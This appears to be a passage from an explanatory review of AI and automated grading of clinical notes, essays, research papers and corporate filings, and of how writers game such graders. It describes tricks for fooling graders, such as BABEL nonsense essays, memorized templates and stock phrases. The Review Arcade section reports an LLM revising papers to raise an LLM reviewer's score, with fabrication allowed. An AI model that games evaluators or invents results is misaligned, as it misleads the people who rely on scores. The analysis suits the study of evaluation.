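Reviewers who have a recording of the visit can judge a note's accuracy separately from its consistency. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes* (Palm, Manikantan and colleagues, 2025), a study from the scribe company Suki, gave reviewers recordings of 97 visits and two notes for each, one written by an AI scribe and one by a doctor who had only heard the recording. On a five-point scale, the doctors' notes averaged 4.47 for internal consistency and 4.13 for accuracy, and the AI notes averaged 4.31 and 3.98. Reviewers found invented content in 20 percent of the doctors' notes and 31 percent of the AI notes. The consistency and accuracy ratings are not strictly comparable, but an invented detail often contradicts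 nothing else in the note, so a consistency check would miss it.

### The 2024 results

NYU Langone Health's *Artificial Intelligence Feedback on Physician Notes Improves Patient Care* (2024) reported gains of up to 34 percent in contingency planning, as well as the 45 percent in clinical assessment. "Up to" means that some gains were smaller. The programme covered internal medicine, pediatrics, general surgery and intensive care. The announcement does not give the starting levels. If 40 of every 100 notes passed at first, a gain of 45 percent could mean that 58 passed afterward, or 85 if the figure is in percentage points.

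The way doctors produced their notes changed much more. Before the programme, they wrote less than 5 percent of inpatient admission and consultation notes using standardized workflows. Afterward, they wrote over 75 percent that way in all four specialties. NYU Langone Health says that these workflows "drove compliance with quality metrics" and that measuring note quality helped get doctors to adopt them.

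The announcement doesn't describe the workflows, but one could be a template with a heading for each thing the grader checks for. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 percent of ordinary notes and 80 percent of template notes contain a contingency plan that the grader accepts. If template use rises from 5 to 75 percent, the share of all notes that pass rises from 32.5 to 67.5 percent, even if doctors plan ahead no more often than before.

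A template can also improve the planning itself. A doctor who has to fill in "ready to go home when" may decide on a milestone a day earlier, and the night team can act on it. But the doctor could instead type "when medically stable", which is true of nearly every patient and gives the night team nothing to act on.

The announcement's title claims better patient care, and the hospital's dashboards track hundreds of measures of safety and effectiveness. But the only improvements the announcement reports are in the notes, not in missed diagnoses, return visits to hospital or deaths. Even a fall in deaths would have been hard to attribute to the grader, because the hospital combined the grader with other safety work.

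Clinical notes have received higher quality scores before, but it was unclear whether they had become more useful. *Electronic health records improve clinical note quality* (2015) found that the average score of outpatient notes rose from 52.0 before electronic records to 80.4 five years after their introduction. NYU Langone blames electronic records for "note bloat", and says that American notes are now four times as long as those in other countries and harder for colleagues to follow. Both accounts may be right, since software that makes it easier to complete every part of a note can also lead clinicians to include too much.

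### Grades and written advice

Showing doctors a grade may not be enough to change their notes much. *Increasing Feedback on Residents' Clinical Reasoning Documentation Using Machine Learning*, by Schaye, Kudlowitz and colleagues, describes a pilot in which 12 NYU residents on a two-week block of night shifts could see on a dashboard whether an earlier model had rated their admission notes high or low. Their notes did not improve significantly overall. Residents who opened the dashboard more often tended to improve more (a correlation of 0.70), but with only 12 people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.9. The keenest residents may also have both checked the dashboard more and tried harder.

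The residents wanted more specific guidance than "high" or "low". They planned to make their differential diagnoses more explicit, give the evidence for them and add alternatives. Any of these additions could be real reasoning or padding.

GPT-4 can supply the specific guidance. Kim, Gelfinbein and Gencerliler took 64 NYU Langone notes that the hospital's grader had marked as unlikely to contain contingency and discharge planning, and compared GPT-4's suggestions with those of senior doctors. On a scale from −10 (the doctor's advice was much better) to +10 (GPT-4's was much better), GPT-4 averaged 2.09 for usefulness and 1.27 for how easy its advice was to understand. The raters compared only the advice, so the study doesn't show whether doctors who follow it plan better. Adding a discharge milestone to a note takes one line, and the grader could then pass the note.

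### Agreement with clinicians

Developers usually validate a grader by comparing its scores with those of clinicians who read the same notes, but the clinicians have to agree with one another first. In the study of residents' notes in New York and Cincinnati, Schaye and colleagues had two raters score 76 of the New York notes. Their agreement was 0.83 for the differential diagnosis and 0.77 for how well the resident explained the reasoning, where 1 is perfect agreement. One rater scored each of the remaining notes.

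Explanations were harder for the software to grade than diagnoses. The researchers dropped the three-level scale and trained models only to separate the best explanations from the rest. The AUROC was 0.85 in New York and 0.75 in Cincinnati, which they consider good enough for giving trainees feedback.

At Salford Royal Hospital in England, clinicians had spent four years checking discharge summaries, the documents that tell a patient's family doctor (GP) what happened in hospital and what to do next. Hudson, James and colleagues (2026), in *Automating the quality monitoring of a hospital discharge summary improvement project*, trained Llama 4, an openly available LLM, on 1,876 of the checked summaries to predict whether a clinician had rated each of three sections "perfect".

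| Section | Rated perfect by clinicians | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions for the GP | 69.5% | 0.962 | 93.2% |
| Advice for patients and carers | 59.7% | 0.954 | 91.7% |
| Medication changes | 90.3% | 0.672 | 85.4% |

The first two results are strong, but the third is weak, and it covers the medication section, where a mistake could leave someone on the wrong drug. A program that called every medication entry perfect would be right 90.3 percent of the time on the usual mix of summaries.

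The published figures for medication entries are also inconsistent. Hudson and colleagues report that the model correctly classified 97.1 percent of perfect entries and 73.0 percent of the others. If both rates came from the same set of entries, the AUROC would be at least 0.71 (0.971 × 0.730), but they report 0.672. They suggest that the more than twenty reviewers may have judged medication entries less consistently, but they did not measure how often the reviewers agreed.

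A clinician needed more than eight minutes to grade each summary, so the hospital could check only about 47 a month, while the model graded 107,000 in 14 minutes. If 70 percent of all summaries were perfect, a sample of 47 could easily show anything from 57 to 83 percent. With 1,000 summaries a month, the expected range narrows to about 67 to 73 percent. An apparent dip in quality at the end of 2019 disappeared in the larger sample. A larger sample reduces chance variation, but it doesn't correct mistakes the grader makes consistently.

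For *Automated Auditing of Hospital Discharge Summaries for Care Transitions* (2026), Dasula, Desikan and Srivastava had a small LLM answer 46 questions about each of 200 American discharge summaries. On average, it found clear answers to 24.9 of the questions per summary. The researchers had no clinicians' answers to compare with the model's, so some of the missing answers may be the model's errors. They are now collecting clinicians' answers for 500 summaries.

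The researchers first tried basing the audit on a guide to good discharge planning, which includes steps such as asking patients open-ended questions. Doctors rarely write such things down, so the audit was unreliable, and they switched to a guide to writing discharge summaries. This made the audit more reliable by limiting it to what doctors put in the document. Dasula and colleagues warn that an item missing from the summary does not mean the patient missed out on care.

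### After doctors start writing for the grader

Schaye and colleagues checked whether their models would keep working over time by training them on notes from 2020 and 2021 and testing them on notes from late 2023. In New York, the AUROC for the lowest diagnosis score fell from 0.91 to 0.87, while the AUROC for the highest rose from 0.81 to 0.89.

The notes themselves had changed a good deal. Clinicians gave the top diagnosis score to 62.4 percent of the earlier New York notes but only 34.8 percent of the later ones, while in Cincinnati the share rose from 38.9 to 47.8 percent. New York had already tried a dashboard with its older model, but these figures don't show that the dashboard caused the fall, because the two sets of notes were not matched and the later set came entirely from July to December, when new residents have just started.

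So the models still worked after two years and with a different mix of notes, but they were not tested on residents who were trying to score well, because nobody was yet using the models to give residents feedback. The Salford notes likewise date from 2017 to 2021, when human reviewers gave doctors feedback and the doctors had no reason to tailor their notes to Llama 4.

A score is informative only if the software rates the note as an expert would and the note reflects what the doctor thought and did. Comparing the software's scores with those of human raters tests only the first condition, because the raters read the same text. Pressure to score well can undermine either condition.

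In another example with invented numbers, 400 of 1,000 notes contain a ranked list of diagnoses before software starts grading them, and in 360 of those the doctor really weighed the alternatives. Once doctors see their scores, they add a ranked list to another 300 notes out of habit, without weighing the alternatives. Human raters and the software both give all 700 notes full marks, so they agree as well as before. But the share of top-scoring notes in which the doctor really weighed the alternatives has fallen from 90 percent to 51 percent.

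Hudson and colleagues warn that their model may become less accurate as writing habits change, and recommend regular checks by clinicians. These checks would catch stock phrases that the software scores highly but a doctor would not, though they would miss most of the 300 lists above, which look fine to anyone who wasn't there. Busy readers can also miss errors in fluent text. *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes a pilot in which residents edited a smaller share of hospital summaries drafted by AI than of those drafted by doctors, although senior doctors found more errors in the AI drafts.

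Changing the scoring questions could help a little. *From Feedback to Checklists* (2025), which is about AI-written notes, criticizes existing scoring guides as static and proposes a checklist that developers can update from users' complaints. If night doctors complained that "when medically stable" was useless, for example, the hospital could stop accepting it, but doctors would then learn to write for the new checklist.

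Hudson and colleagues also propose using their model to evaluate software that rewrites discharge summaries. This would let developers optimize for the model's score much more heavily than doctors do, because they could try thousands of phrasings and keep whichever scored best.

### Scored notes and the care behind them

A direct test would compare doctors' notes with what observers saw them do, before and after a hospital introduced an AI grader. No published study appears to have done this. Berdahl and colleagues showed that observers in emergency departments can make such a comparison, but they studied notes written under the old billing rules.

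The closest evidence is older and concerns scores that people assigned. Edwards, Neri and colleagues examined notes on outpatients with diabetes or heart disease in *Association of note quality and quality of care* (2014). They checked 239 notes by 111 doctors against a nine-item list, according to *Study*, a Becker's Hospital Review news item on the research. The medication list was missing from 19 percent of the notes and the follow-up appointment from 18 percent. What the doctors included or left out was not correlated with how their patients did.

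The study is small, and the health of people with long-term illnesses depends on much besides one visit. The study also predates AI graders, so it cannot show what happens when doctors write for one. But it is evidence against assuming that care has improved when note scores rise.

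## Automated scoring of essays and research papers

People were trying to fool essay-scoring software long before LLMs existed, and test companies have published some of the methods that worked. Unlike a medical note, which can be false because it describes a patient, a test essay mostly shows how well someone writes. Essay studies can therefore show what graders reward, but not how often professionals misreport what happened.

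### How e-rater predicts a score

*Automated Essay Scoring Using Transformer Models* (2021) describes one of the first essay scorers, Project Essay Grade, from the early 1960s. Its developer measured features such as length, grammar and punctuation, then used regression to find the weights that best reproduced human scores. Length had a correlation of 0.51, so students could easily raise their scores by writing more.

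The Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the GRE admissions test for graduate schools, has used a scorer called e-rater since 1999 (Attali and Burstein, 2006, *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2*). The features it measures include organization, development, sentence variety, word length, rare vocabulary, and errors in grammar and usage (Cahill, Chodorow and Flor, 2018, *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*). The software multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results to predict a score. It also flags essays that look off-topic or repetitive, and in high-stakes tests a person usually reads those.

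Suppose, with invented weights, that a scorer uses only two features:

score = 1 + 0.005 × words + 0.2 × rare words per 100 words

A student who writes 300 words, with 2 rare words per 100, scores 1 + 1.5 + 0.4 = 2.9. Another who writes 500 words, with 5 rare words per 100, scores 1 + 2.5 + 1 = 4.5. In ordinary essays, length and rare words predict quality quite well, because a fluent writer writes more in the time allowed and also tends to know more words.

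Now the first student memorizes a 200-word passage with 19 rare words and adds it to the essay. The essay now has 500 words and 25 rare words, so it also gets 4.5, although its argument is no better. As Goodhart's law predicts, the score no longer distinguishes the two students.

E-rater's list doesn't include a simple word count, but Cahill and colleagues say scoring models often pick up on length. They also recount earlier attempts to fool e-rater. In a 2001 study, experts who tried to trick it found it easier to get an undeserved high score than an undeserved low one, and repeating paragraphs worked. Subtler changes had less effect. When researchers replaced up to 5 percent of the words in GRE essays with longer, rarer synonyms, 80 to 90 percent of the scores stayed the same.

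### Nonsense that scores five or six

Les Perelman, a critic of automated scoring, wanted to know whether software could fool these graders without understanding anything. With Louis Sobel, Milo Beckman and Damien Jiang, he built the Basic Automatic B.S. Essay Language Generator, or BABEL. It turns a few keywords from a user into grammatical but nonsensical sentences full of rare words, such as "Why is imaginativeness so pulverous to happenstance?"

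Perelman's *BABEL Generator* lists e-rater's scores for 38 of these essays, which the team submitted to a GRE practice website. On the test's six-point scale, 16 essays got a 6, 18 got a 5 and 4 got a 4. The site's comments on top-scoring essays praised their "clear and insightful position on the issue".

| Length of the nonsense essay | Scored 4 | Scored 5 | Scored 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 481 to 536 words | 4 | 0 | 0 |
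| 558 to 858 words | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| 896 to 998 words | 0 | 12 | 16 |

None of these essays has an argument, so better reasoning cannot explain why the longer ones scored higher. Another essay, at 1,071 words, got a zero and a warning that it was too long to score accurately.

These were practice scores. On the real GRE, e-rater supplied only one of each essay's two scores. Cahill and colleagues report that when the two scores differ greatly, ETS sends the essay to expert readers and typically discards e-rater's score. BABEL therefore showed a serious weakness in the software but did not show that nonsense could earn a top mark on the actual test.

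### A detector for BABEL

Cahill and colleagues, two of whom worked at ETS, generated more than 100,000 BABEL essays on 100 test questions. Most got a 4 or 5 from the 2014 version of e-rater, and none set off its existing warnings. A 2016 version with new features, including one for coherence, gave many of them lower scores, but the scores were still far higher than the essays deserved.

The researchers then trained a classifier to recognize BABEL essays from the same features that e-rater uses for scoring. In a linear formula with a positive weight on rare vocabulary, adding rare words always raises the score, however odd the essay becomes. A classifier can learn that no student uses words as rare as BABEL's. The researchers' classifier made no mistakes on 41,260 test essays, about half of them by students.

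It also rarely flagged real essays, with 90 flags among 434,656 student essays in the paper's breakdown by task. The abstract gives 76, which is the number for one of the five tasks. Human graders had scored 89 of the 90 flagged essays 1 or lower, or marked them impossible to score.

Perelman replied in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* (2020) that the detector solves a problem that does not exist, because no student could run BABEL during a test. He wrote that test-preparation companies already know e-rater's flaws and teach students to exploit them. He added that the new version still seemed to reward complicated nonsense.

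Cahill and colleagues themselves called BABEL an extreme case that students were unlikely to imitate. Perelman's objection is a good one, because perfect accuracy against one generator is weak evidence that a detector would catch a student who mixes a few impressive phrases into an otherwise readable essay. The researchers also tried a more general test, which measures how closely the words in an essay are related in meaning. On four of the five tasks, BABEL's most cohesive essays only matched the students' least cohesive ones. But the two groups overlapped considerably on the fifth, and a well-written memorized passage could be perfectly cohesive.

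### Templates that students can memorize

Samant, Becker and colleagues (2025) studied the Pearson Test of English in *Automatic Detection of Inauthentic Templated Responses in English Language Assessments*. Scores on English tests like this one can affect access to jobs, university places and residency. Some test-takers memorize an essay with gaps and fill in the topic on the day, a method that works in the exam room. One template found online has the phrase "a colossal upsurge in the number of people believing" in its opening, and continues with linking phrases and advanced vocabulary that would suit almost any question.

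Pearson's detector compares each essay with a list of known templates and with the question, then measures how much of the text matches neither. In a test on 106 essays, it flagged 32 of the 55 that experts had labeled heavily templated and none of the other 51. With so few essays, the true false-alarm rate could still be almost 6 percent.

People also find it hard to recognize templated essays. Two readers who labeled 4,000 essays as templated or not agreed on 77 percent of them. A reader who sees a template for the first time often gives the writer the benefit of the doubt, and recognizes it only after seeing nearly the same sentences several times.

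After Pearson introduced the detector, the share of essays it flagged fell steadily. Recent essays and social media posts showed that students had switched to new templates rather than given them up. Detections jumped after each update, then declined again as word spread. Samant and colleagues do not publish the rates.

The advice to students also changed, which Pearson welcomed. Online videos now more often warn that a template alone will not earn a high score, and that students must address the question and fill the gaps with more than single words. Students who follow this advice have to write some English themselves, so the detector may have improved some essays even though others escaped it.

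### LLM graders and university essays

Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash on 761 psychology essays from three British universities. They used a fifth of the essays to choose the best of 27 prompts for each model, and the rest to compare the models' marks with the official ones.

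| University | Essays in the test | Same degree class as the human mark | Best single model's rank correlation with human marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 106 | 63% | 0.67 |
| Nottingham | 138 | 53% | 0.46 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 364 | 35% | 0.43 |

The degree-class figures come from a weighted average of the three models. For comparison, earlier research on compulsory parts of a psychology degree found correlations of 0.47 to 0.93 between two human markers. The best result at Cambridge falls within that range, and the other two fall just below it.

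The models' marks also clustered near the middle of the scale. When the human marks for two essays differed by 10 points, the models' marks differed by only 2.5 to 3 points on average. The models marked first-class essays about 12 points too low and essays below 50 almost 12 points too high. Neither telling the models to avoid bunching their marks nor giving them the university's full marking guide made any of them more accurate.

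Some of this bunching comes from luck in the human marks. The essays with the highest marks include some that the marker overrated, and almost any second marker would give those less. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, checked for this in four sets of American essays with two human scores per essay. He sorted the essays by the first person's score and compared the LLMs' scores with the second person's. The bunching remained clear in two sets, was absent from the third, and reversed in the fourth. LLM graders can compress the scale, but comparing their scores with a single human mark per essay is a poor way to measure by how much.

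Using several models did not solve the problem in the British study. All three erred in the same direction on 63 percent of the essays, compared with the 19 percent Corsi and colleagues would have expected from independent errors. A writer who finds something that one model overrates may therefore get higher scores from the others too, though the study did not test this.

### Length, long sentences and style

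An earlier press summary, University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays*, said that the models rewarded "style over substance" by giving higher marks for length, vocabulary and complex sentences. In the full paper, however, both humans and the models gave higher marks to longer, more information-dense essays and to essays with richer vocabulary. Only sentence complexity predicted the models' marks but not the human ones.

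Measures of language and the university together explained 38.5 percent of the variation in the models' combined marks but only 11.1 percent of the variation in the human marks. Some of this gap could arise because human marks are noisier and so harder to predict. The students wrote for human markers, so the study does not show what would happen if they deliberately lengthened their sentences.

*Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that two open models, Llama and Qwen 2.5, consistently scored essays with informal language or non-native phrasing below the human marks. Changes in style mattered much less in mathematics and programming, where answers are easier to verify. If graders of professional records behaved similarly, a clinician writing in a second language could lose points for an accurate note.

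### Severity and halo

Two graders can rank essays equally well and still give very different scores. Sunkavalli compared 12 LLMs on 977 Brazilian practice essays scored out of 1,000. Every model's correlation with the human scores was between 0.47 and 0.56, but the most lenient model averaged 30 points above the humans and the most severe averaged 189 below.

On the American essays, the harshest and most lenient LLMs differed by 15 to 33 percent of the scale, while two trained humans differed by about 1 percent. Comparing the extremes of 11 models with two people exaggerates the contrast, but on a fairer measure of spread the models still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the humans.

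A model's severity matters when a score has a pass mark. Of all the Brazilian essays, 56 percent passed with the human graders but failed with one severe model when the pass mark was 600. After Sunkavalli corrected the model's average severity using 100 human-scored essays, that share fell to 10 percent, but the model now passed another 16 percent that the humans had failed.

Severity also changes when a company updates its model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the same essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5 did. An organization that updated its grader could mistake such a drop for a decline in writing, or miss record drift that occurred at the same time. Scoring the same 20 essays before and after an update would usually have revealed four of the five changes that Sunkavalli studied. Detecting the smallest change would have required about 100 essays.

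A halo effect occurs when a grader's overall impression influences marks that should be separate, such as those for grammar and argument. When Sunkavalli compared LLMs with two human graders on the same essays and criteria, no LLM showed more halo than the more affected human. His first comparison had suggested that LLMs might show more than trained humans, but it used different essays and criteria for the two groups. He considers the question unresolved. Asking for each mark in a separate request roughly halved the effect among cheaper models, which supports Almog and colleagues' use of separate prompts in their caption experiment.

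These results come from particular models and prompts, and others have done better. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (2025) reviewed research since 2022 and found that agreement varied substantially between studies. In *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026), LLMs scored Estonian exams about as accurately and consistently as human raters.

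### Which old tricks still work

The crudest tricks have become less reliable. In *Measuring What Matters*, Walsh and Ivan (2026) tested a scorer made by their employer, Acuity Insights. Students read about a difficult situation, such as a dispute between teammates, and explain what they would do. An LLM looks for particular features in their answers, and a simpler model turns those features into a score. The researchers altered 545 answers and rescored them.

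| Addition to the answer | Average words | Average score, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54 | 3.11 |
| A second copy of the whole answer | 107 | 2.82 |
| A sentence naming the skill being tested | 62 | 3.09 |
| A sentence retelling the situation | 96 | 3.12 |
| A stock sentence about being respectful | 66 | 3.28 |

Duplicating an answer lowered its score, although it had added 0.93 points on a 1-to-6 scale in an earlier study of a scorer without an LLM. Retelling the situation made answers 77 percent longer but raised their scores very little. Even random changes to 30 percent of the characters had little effect, which is useful in a test that isn't meant to measure spelling.

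The stock sentence raised scores a little. In it, the student promises to approach the situation in a "respectful, non-confrontational, and non-judgmental manner", which a student could memorize and add to many answers. Scores also became less spread out, which suggests that weak answers gained the most. The sentence is relevant to the question, so the scorer cannot discount it as padding, but it does not show that the student would behave that way. A doctor who adds "when medically stable" to every discharge plan exploits the same weakness.

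The reward for length has weakened in some LLM graders, but it hasn't disappeared. *Are Large Language Models Good Essay Graders?* (2024) found that human raters often gave longer essays higher scores, while LLMs graded differently. ChatGPT also rewarded length less than people did in the caption experiment, but all three models in the British study still gave longer essays higher marks. Padding a record for an LLM may raise a professional's score with one grader but lower it with another.

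Giving a grader the correct answer makes it harder to fool. In *Gaming the Answer Matcher* (2026), LLMs graded exam answers against a reference answer, and making the answers wordier or otherwise altering them to fool the LLMs almost always lowered the scores. Graders of professional records rarely have such a reference, although a transcript of the visit or call can sometimes serve as one.

Fluent text has also become much easier to produce. In *AI-generated Essays* (2024), experienced GRE raters scored essays by several LLMs without knowing that software had written them. The newer models' essays averaged between 4 and 5 out of 6. Professionals can often use an LLM for their writing, unlike students in an exam room, who can use neither an LLM nor BABEL.

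### Rewriting research papers for an LLM reviewer

A research paper is closer to a professional record than an essay is, because it reports what the researchers did and found. *Review Arcade* (Hatzel, Steindl and Strich, 2026) examined 984 papers submitted to a leading reviewing system for language-technology conferences. About a third had been rejected. Six LLMs reviewed each paper using five different prompts and gave it an overall score from 1 to 5.

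The best combination of model and prompt missed the average human score by 0.65 points, while giving every paper a 2.5 would have missed by 0.68. The LLMs did better at ranking papers, with correlations of up to 0.39 for the best prompt, although this measure compared each LLM review with whichever human review was closest to it. Human reviewers had a correlation of only 0.26 with one another. The LLM scores also varied when four of the models reviewed the same paper three times with the same prompt, with at least one score differing in 40.5 percent of cases.

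The researchers then simulated an author who keeps revising a paper to please the reviewer. An LLM, Qwen3.6, reviewed the paper, proposed an edit in response to its own review, and repeated this for ten rounds. One version of the instructions allowed only superficial edits, while another encouraged anything that might get the paper accepted, including invented results.

| Treatment | Score fell | No change | Score rose |
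|---|---|---|---|
| No edits, only repeated reviews | 28% | 45% | 27% |
| Superficial edits only | 22% | 42% | 36% |
| Neutral editing instructions | 25% | 44% | 31% |
| Fabrication allowed | 28% | 36% | 36% |

Superficial editing raised the scores of 36 percent of papers, but scores also rose for 27 percent of papers without any edits, because the reviews vary by chance. The gap between rises and falls is therefore a more useful measure, and it was 14 percentage points with superficial edits and almost zero without edits. The effect was small overall and somewhat larger for rejected papers, of which 42 percent scored higher and 19 percent lower.

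Giving Qwen3.6 permission to fabricate did not help more. It rarely invented results and mostly added material about methods. Hatzel and colleagues suggest that its safety training limited how much it fabricated, or that the additions contradicted other parts of the paper. A human author who invents results carefully could do better, so the experiment does not show that LLM reviewers detect fabrication.

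It is also unclear how much of the gain came from gaming the reviewer. Most of the superficial edits clarified or reorganized the text, which may have made some papers easier to read, and no human reviewed the edited versions. The author and the reviewer used the same model and review prompt, which probably made it easier to raise the score than it would be with an unknown reviewer.

### Grammar edits that change the meaning

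A writer who only wants to sound more polished may end up saying something different. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) used 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student had revised their essay after receiving comments from an expert. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to three LLMs, with instructions that ranged from making a general revision to correcting only the grammar.

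The comparison used software that converts each text into a point on a map, where texts with similar meanings lie close together. The students' own revisions moved their essays short distances in many directions. The LLMs moved them much further and mostly in the same direction, and the shift was still large when the instructions allowed only grammar corrections. A text's position also depends on its style, so distance alone doesn't prove that an essay's argument changed.

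One student wrote that the benefits of self-driving cars did not outweigh the drawbacks, so "perhaps America is not ready" for them. A grammar edit by Claude Haiku changed this to the drawbacks not outweighing the benefits, and removed the word "perhaps". In a medical note, the same kind of edit could turn a suspected diagnosis into a definite one without the doctor intending it.

The researchers also asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them access to an LLM. The proportion of neutral essays was 69 percent higher among heavy users than among people without access. Participants chose how much to use the LLM, so people with weaker opinions may have relied on it more. Heavy users said their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied with them as people who wrote without help. A professional's approval of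 an edited record may therefore be weak evidence that it still matches what they meant.

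## Company filings and compliance records read by software

Companies listed on American stock exchanges file annual reports (10-Ks) and shorter quarterly reports (10-Qs) with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Auditors check the annual accounts, but managers and lawyers write most of the text around them. Many investment firms use software to judge from that text how good or bad the news is, and some trade on the result. A company that wants a higher share price therefore has a reason to write for the software.

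In *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening* (2020), Cao, Jiang and colleagues tested whether companies write their filings to suit the software that reads them. The 2022 draft covers 324,607 filings from 2004 to 2016, all written by professionals with money at stake. The *Review of Financial Studies* published the final version in 2023.

### Counting negative words

The simplest software for judging tone counts how many words in a filing are on a list of negative words, then divides by the total number of words. For years the usual list came from a Harvard dictionary of general English, but Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald found that almost three-quarters of the words it marks as negative, such as "liability", are not usually negative in a financial document. In 2011 they published a list made for finance, which became the leading one for software. The filings that Cao and colleagues studied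 contained an average of about 163 words from the new list and 404 from the old one per 10,000 words.

The new list includes "declined" and "closure." A hypothetical retailer has closed two stores, and its sales have fallen by 4 percent.

| Sentence in the filing | Words on the new list |
|---|---|
| Sales declined by 4 percent after the closure of two stores. | 2 |
| Sales were 4 percent lower, with two fewer stores. | 0 |
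| Sales at our newest stores grew by 6 percent. | 0 |

The second sentence gives a human reader nearly the same information as the first. The third may be true, but it leaves out the fall in sales, and the word count does not capture that difference.

### Finding the machine readers

Until June 2017, the SEC published logs of downloads from EDGAR, its website for company filings. Cao and colleagues counted a visitor as a machine if its internet address downloaded filings from more than 50 companies in a day, or if the log identified it as a web crawler. By this measure, machine downloads of 10-Ks and 10-Qs rose from 360,861 in 2003 to about 165 million in 2016, and their share of all downloads rose from 39 to 78 percent. The researchers estimated how many machine readers a company would expect for its next filing by averaging the machine downloads of its filings over the previous four quarters.

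A download does not prove that software scored the text. The researchers traced the busiest addresses to investment firms, and five of the top ten firms were hedge funds that trade by computer model, including Renaissance Technologies and Two Sigma. But the top 20 firms made only about 2.5 million downloads between 2004 and 2016, so nearly all the machine traffic came from elsewhere. Some may have come from data companies that supply investors, and some from academics.

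The timing of trades is better evidence that the machine-download measure captures investors' software. When a filing had one standard deviation more machine downloads, or roughly six times as many, the first profitable trade after its release came 13 to 22 seconds sooner on average.

Companies that expected more machine readers filed documents that software could process more easily. NBER's *Corporate Reporting in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a summary of the study, gives the example of a table tagged so that a program can recognize it as one. Such formatting helps the software without changing what the company reports. An increase of one standard deviation in machine downloads was associated with an increase of 0.18 to 0.24 standard deviations in machine readability, while human downloads made no difference.

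### Before and after the 2011 list

Negative words are harder to interpret, since a company may use fewer of them because it is doing well. The publication of the new list helps separate this explanation from writing for software. If companies were writing for software, those with many machine readers should have started to avoid the words on the new list after 2011, but they had no such reason to avoid words that only the old dictionary marked as negative.

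Cao and colleagues compared filings from 2004 to 2010 with filings from 2012 to 2016. The table shows how much stronger the link between machine downloads and the use of each kind of word became after 2011. Figures are in words per 10,000 for a one-standard-deviation increase in machine downloads.

| Negative words | Comparing companies within an industry | Comparing each company with itself |
|---|---|---|
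| New list | 11 fewer | 9 fewer |
| Old list | 2 more (could be chance) | 5 more |
| New list minus old list | 13 fewer | 14 fewer |

The drop of 9 to 11 words is about 6 percent of the average number of new-list words. The rise in old-list words suggests that some writers replaced new-list words with synonyms found only on the old list. Until 2011, the gap between the two lists moved similarly in the third of filings with the most expected machine readers and the third with the fewest, but the two groups diverged after that.

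The finance list also includes words that concern lawsuits, express uncertainty, or sound very confident or very hesitant. Companies with more machine readers cut back on all of these after 2011. An increase of one standard deviation in machine downloads was associated with a drop of 0.19 standard deviations in lawsuit words.

### How firm the result is

The effect is modest, and measuring it per standard deviation of machine downloads makes it look larger than it would be for most pairs of companies. Machine downloads grew more than 400-fold over the period, which accounts for much of their variation. Two companies filing in the same year would usually have download counts that differ by less than a factor of six, so their wording would differ by less than the table suggests.

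The ten words whose counts per filing fell most include "restatement", "misstatement", "restructuring" and "termination". Many of these describe specific events, and companies had fewer bad events to report as they recovered from the 2008 financial crisis. The result held when the researchers controlled for forced changes of chief executive, restatements of accounts and restructurings. Other bad news, such as a closed factory, could still explain part of the fall, but only if it became rarer specifically at companies with many machine readers.

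A more troublesome alternative explanation is that companies avoided words on the finance list to reassure human analysts, who know that "restatement" is worse news than "liability". Cao and colleagues accounted for the number of human downloads, but their main comparison did not allow the effect of those downloads to change after 2011. The best evidence against this explanation is the timing of the change in wording, since human analysts did not need a published list to recognize bad news. The 2011 cutoff is somewhat imprecise, because Loughran and McDonald had posted their paper online in 2009, though few researchers cited it before 2011.

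The combined evidence makes it likely that software changed how companies wrote. The same comparison of two lists could reveal record drift wherever else a grader starts to count some words and not their synonyms.

### Why some companies soften more than others

Cao and colleagues also built a model of the company's choice. In a simplified version, a company softens its tone by an amount *a*, and each unit raises the share price by *λ*. The company values each unit of share price at *k*. Softening puts its reputation at risk and may get it sued, at a cost of *ca*². The company therefore chooses *a* to make

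kλa − ca²

as large as possible, which gives

a = kλ/(2c)

If kλ = 4, the company softens by 2 when the legal risk c is 1, but by only 1 when c doubles to 2.

The filings mostly fit these predictions. In the quarter of industries where lawsuits were most likely, the drop in new-list words relative to old-list words was 40 percent smaller than in the rest. The drop was about a third larger at companies about to raise money, which gained more from a high share price, than at other companies, though that difference could easily be due to chance.

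Investors who know that a typical company's softening raises its tone score by 2 can subtract 2 from every score, so softening no longer fools them. But a company that writes plainly then looks worse than it is, because investors subtract 2 from its score as well. Like the family with 101 well-read books in Hardt and colleagues' school example, it has to do something otherwise useless, in this case soften its language, to keep its place.

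### Does softer wording mislead?

The study does not compare the filings with what was happening inside the companies, so it cannot show how many rewordings hid something. "Sales were 4 percent lower" hides nothing from a person who reads it, but it distorts a word counter's score and misleads anyone who sees only that score.

The score may have become less useful. Cao and colleagues found that the finance list predicted share returns less well after 2011, as Goodhart's law would predict. But they point out that many published methods of predicting returns work less well once investors trade on them. That would happen even if companies had not changed their wording.

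Investors may also be skeptical of cheerful language. Druz, Wagner and colleagues (2020) studied executives' earnings calls with investors and analysts. When executives became less negative, the response was positive, but the relationship was weak, so a company that removes negative words may gain less than it hopes.

### Software that reads sentences and listens to voices

In 2018 Google released BERT, a language model that accounts for how the words in a sentence relate to one another. It can recognize "sales were 4 percent lower" as bad news even though none of those words is on the list of negative terms. To get a better score from BERT, a company has to change the sentence more thoroughly, leave it out, or run drafts through similar software until the score improves. According to news reports cited by Cao and colleagues, some investor-relations departments do test their drafts with such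 software.

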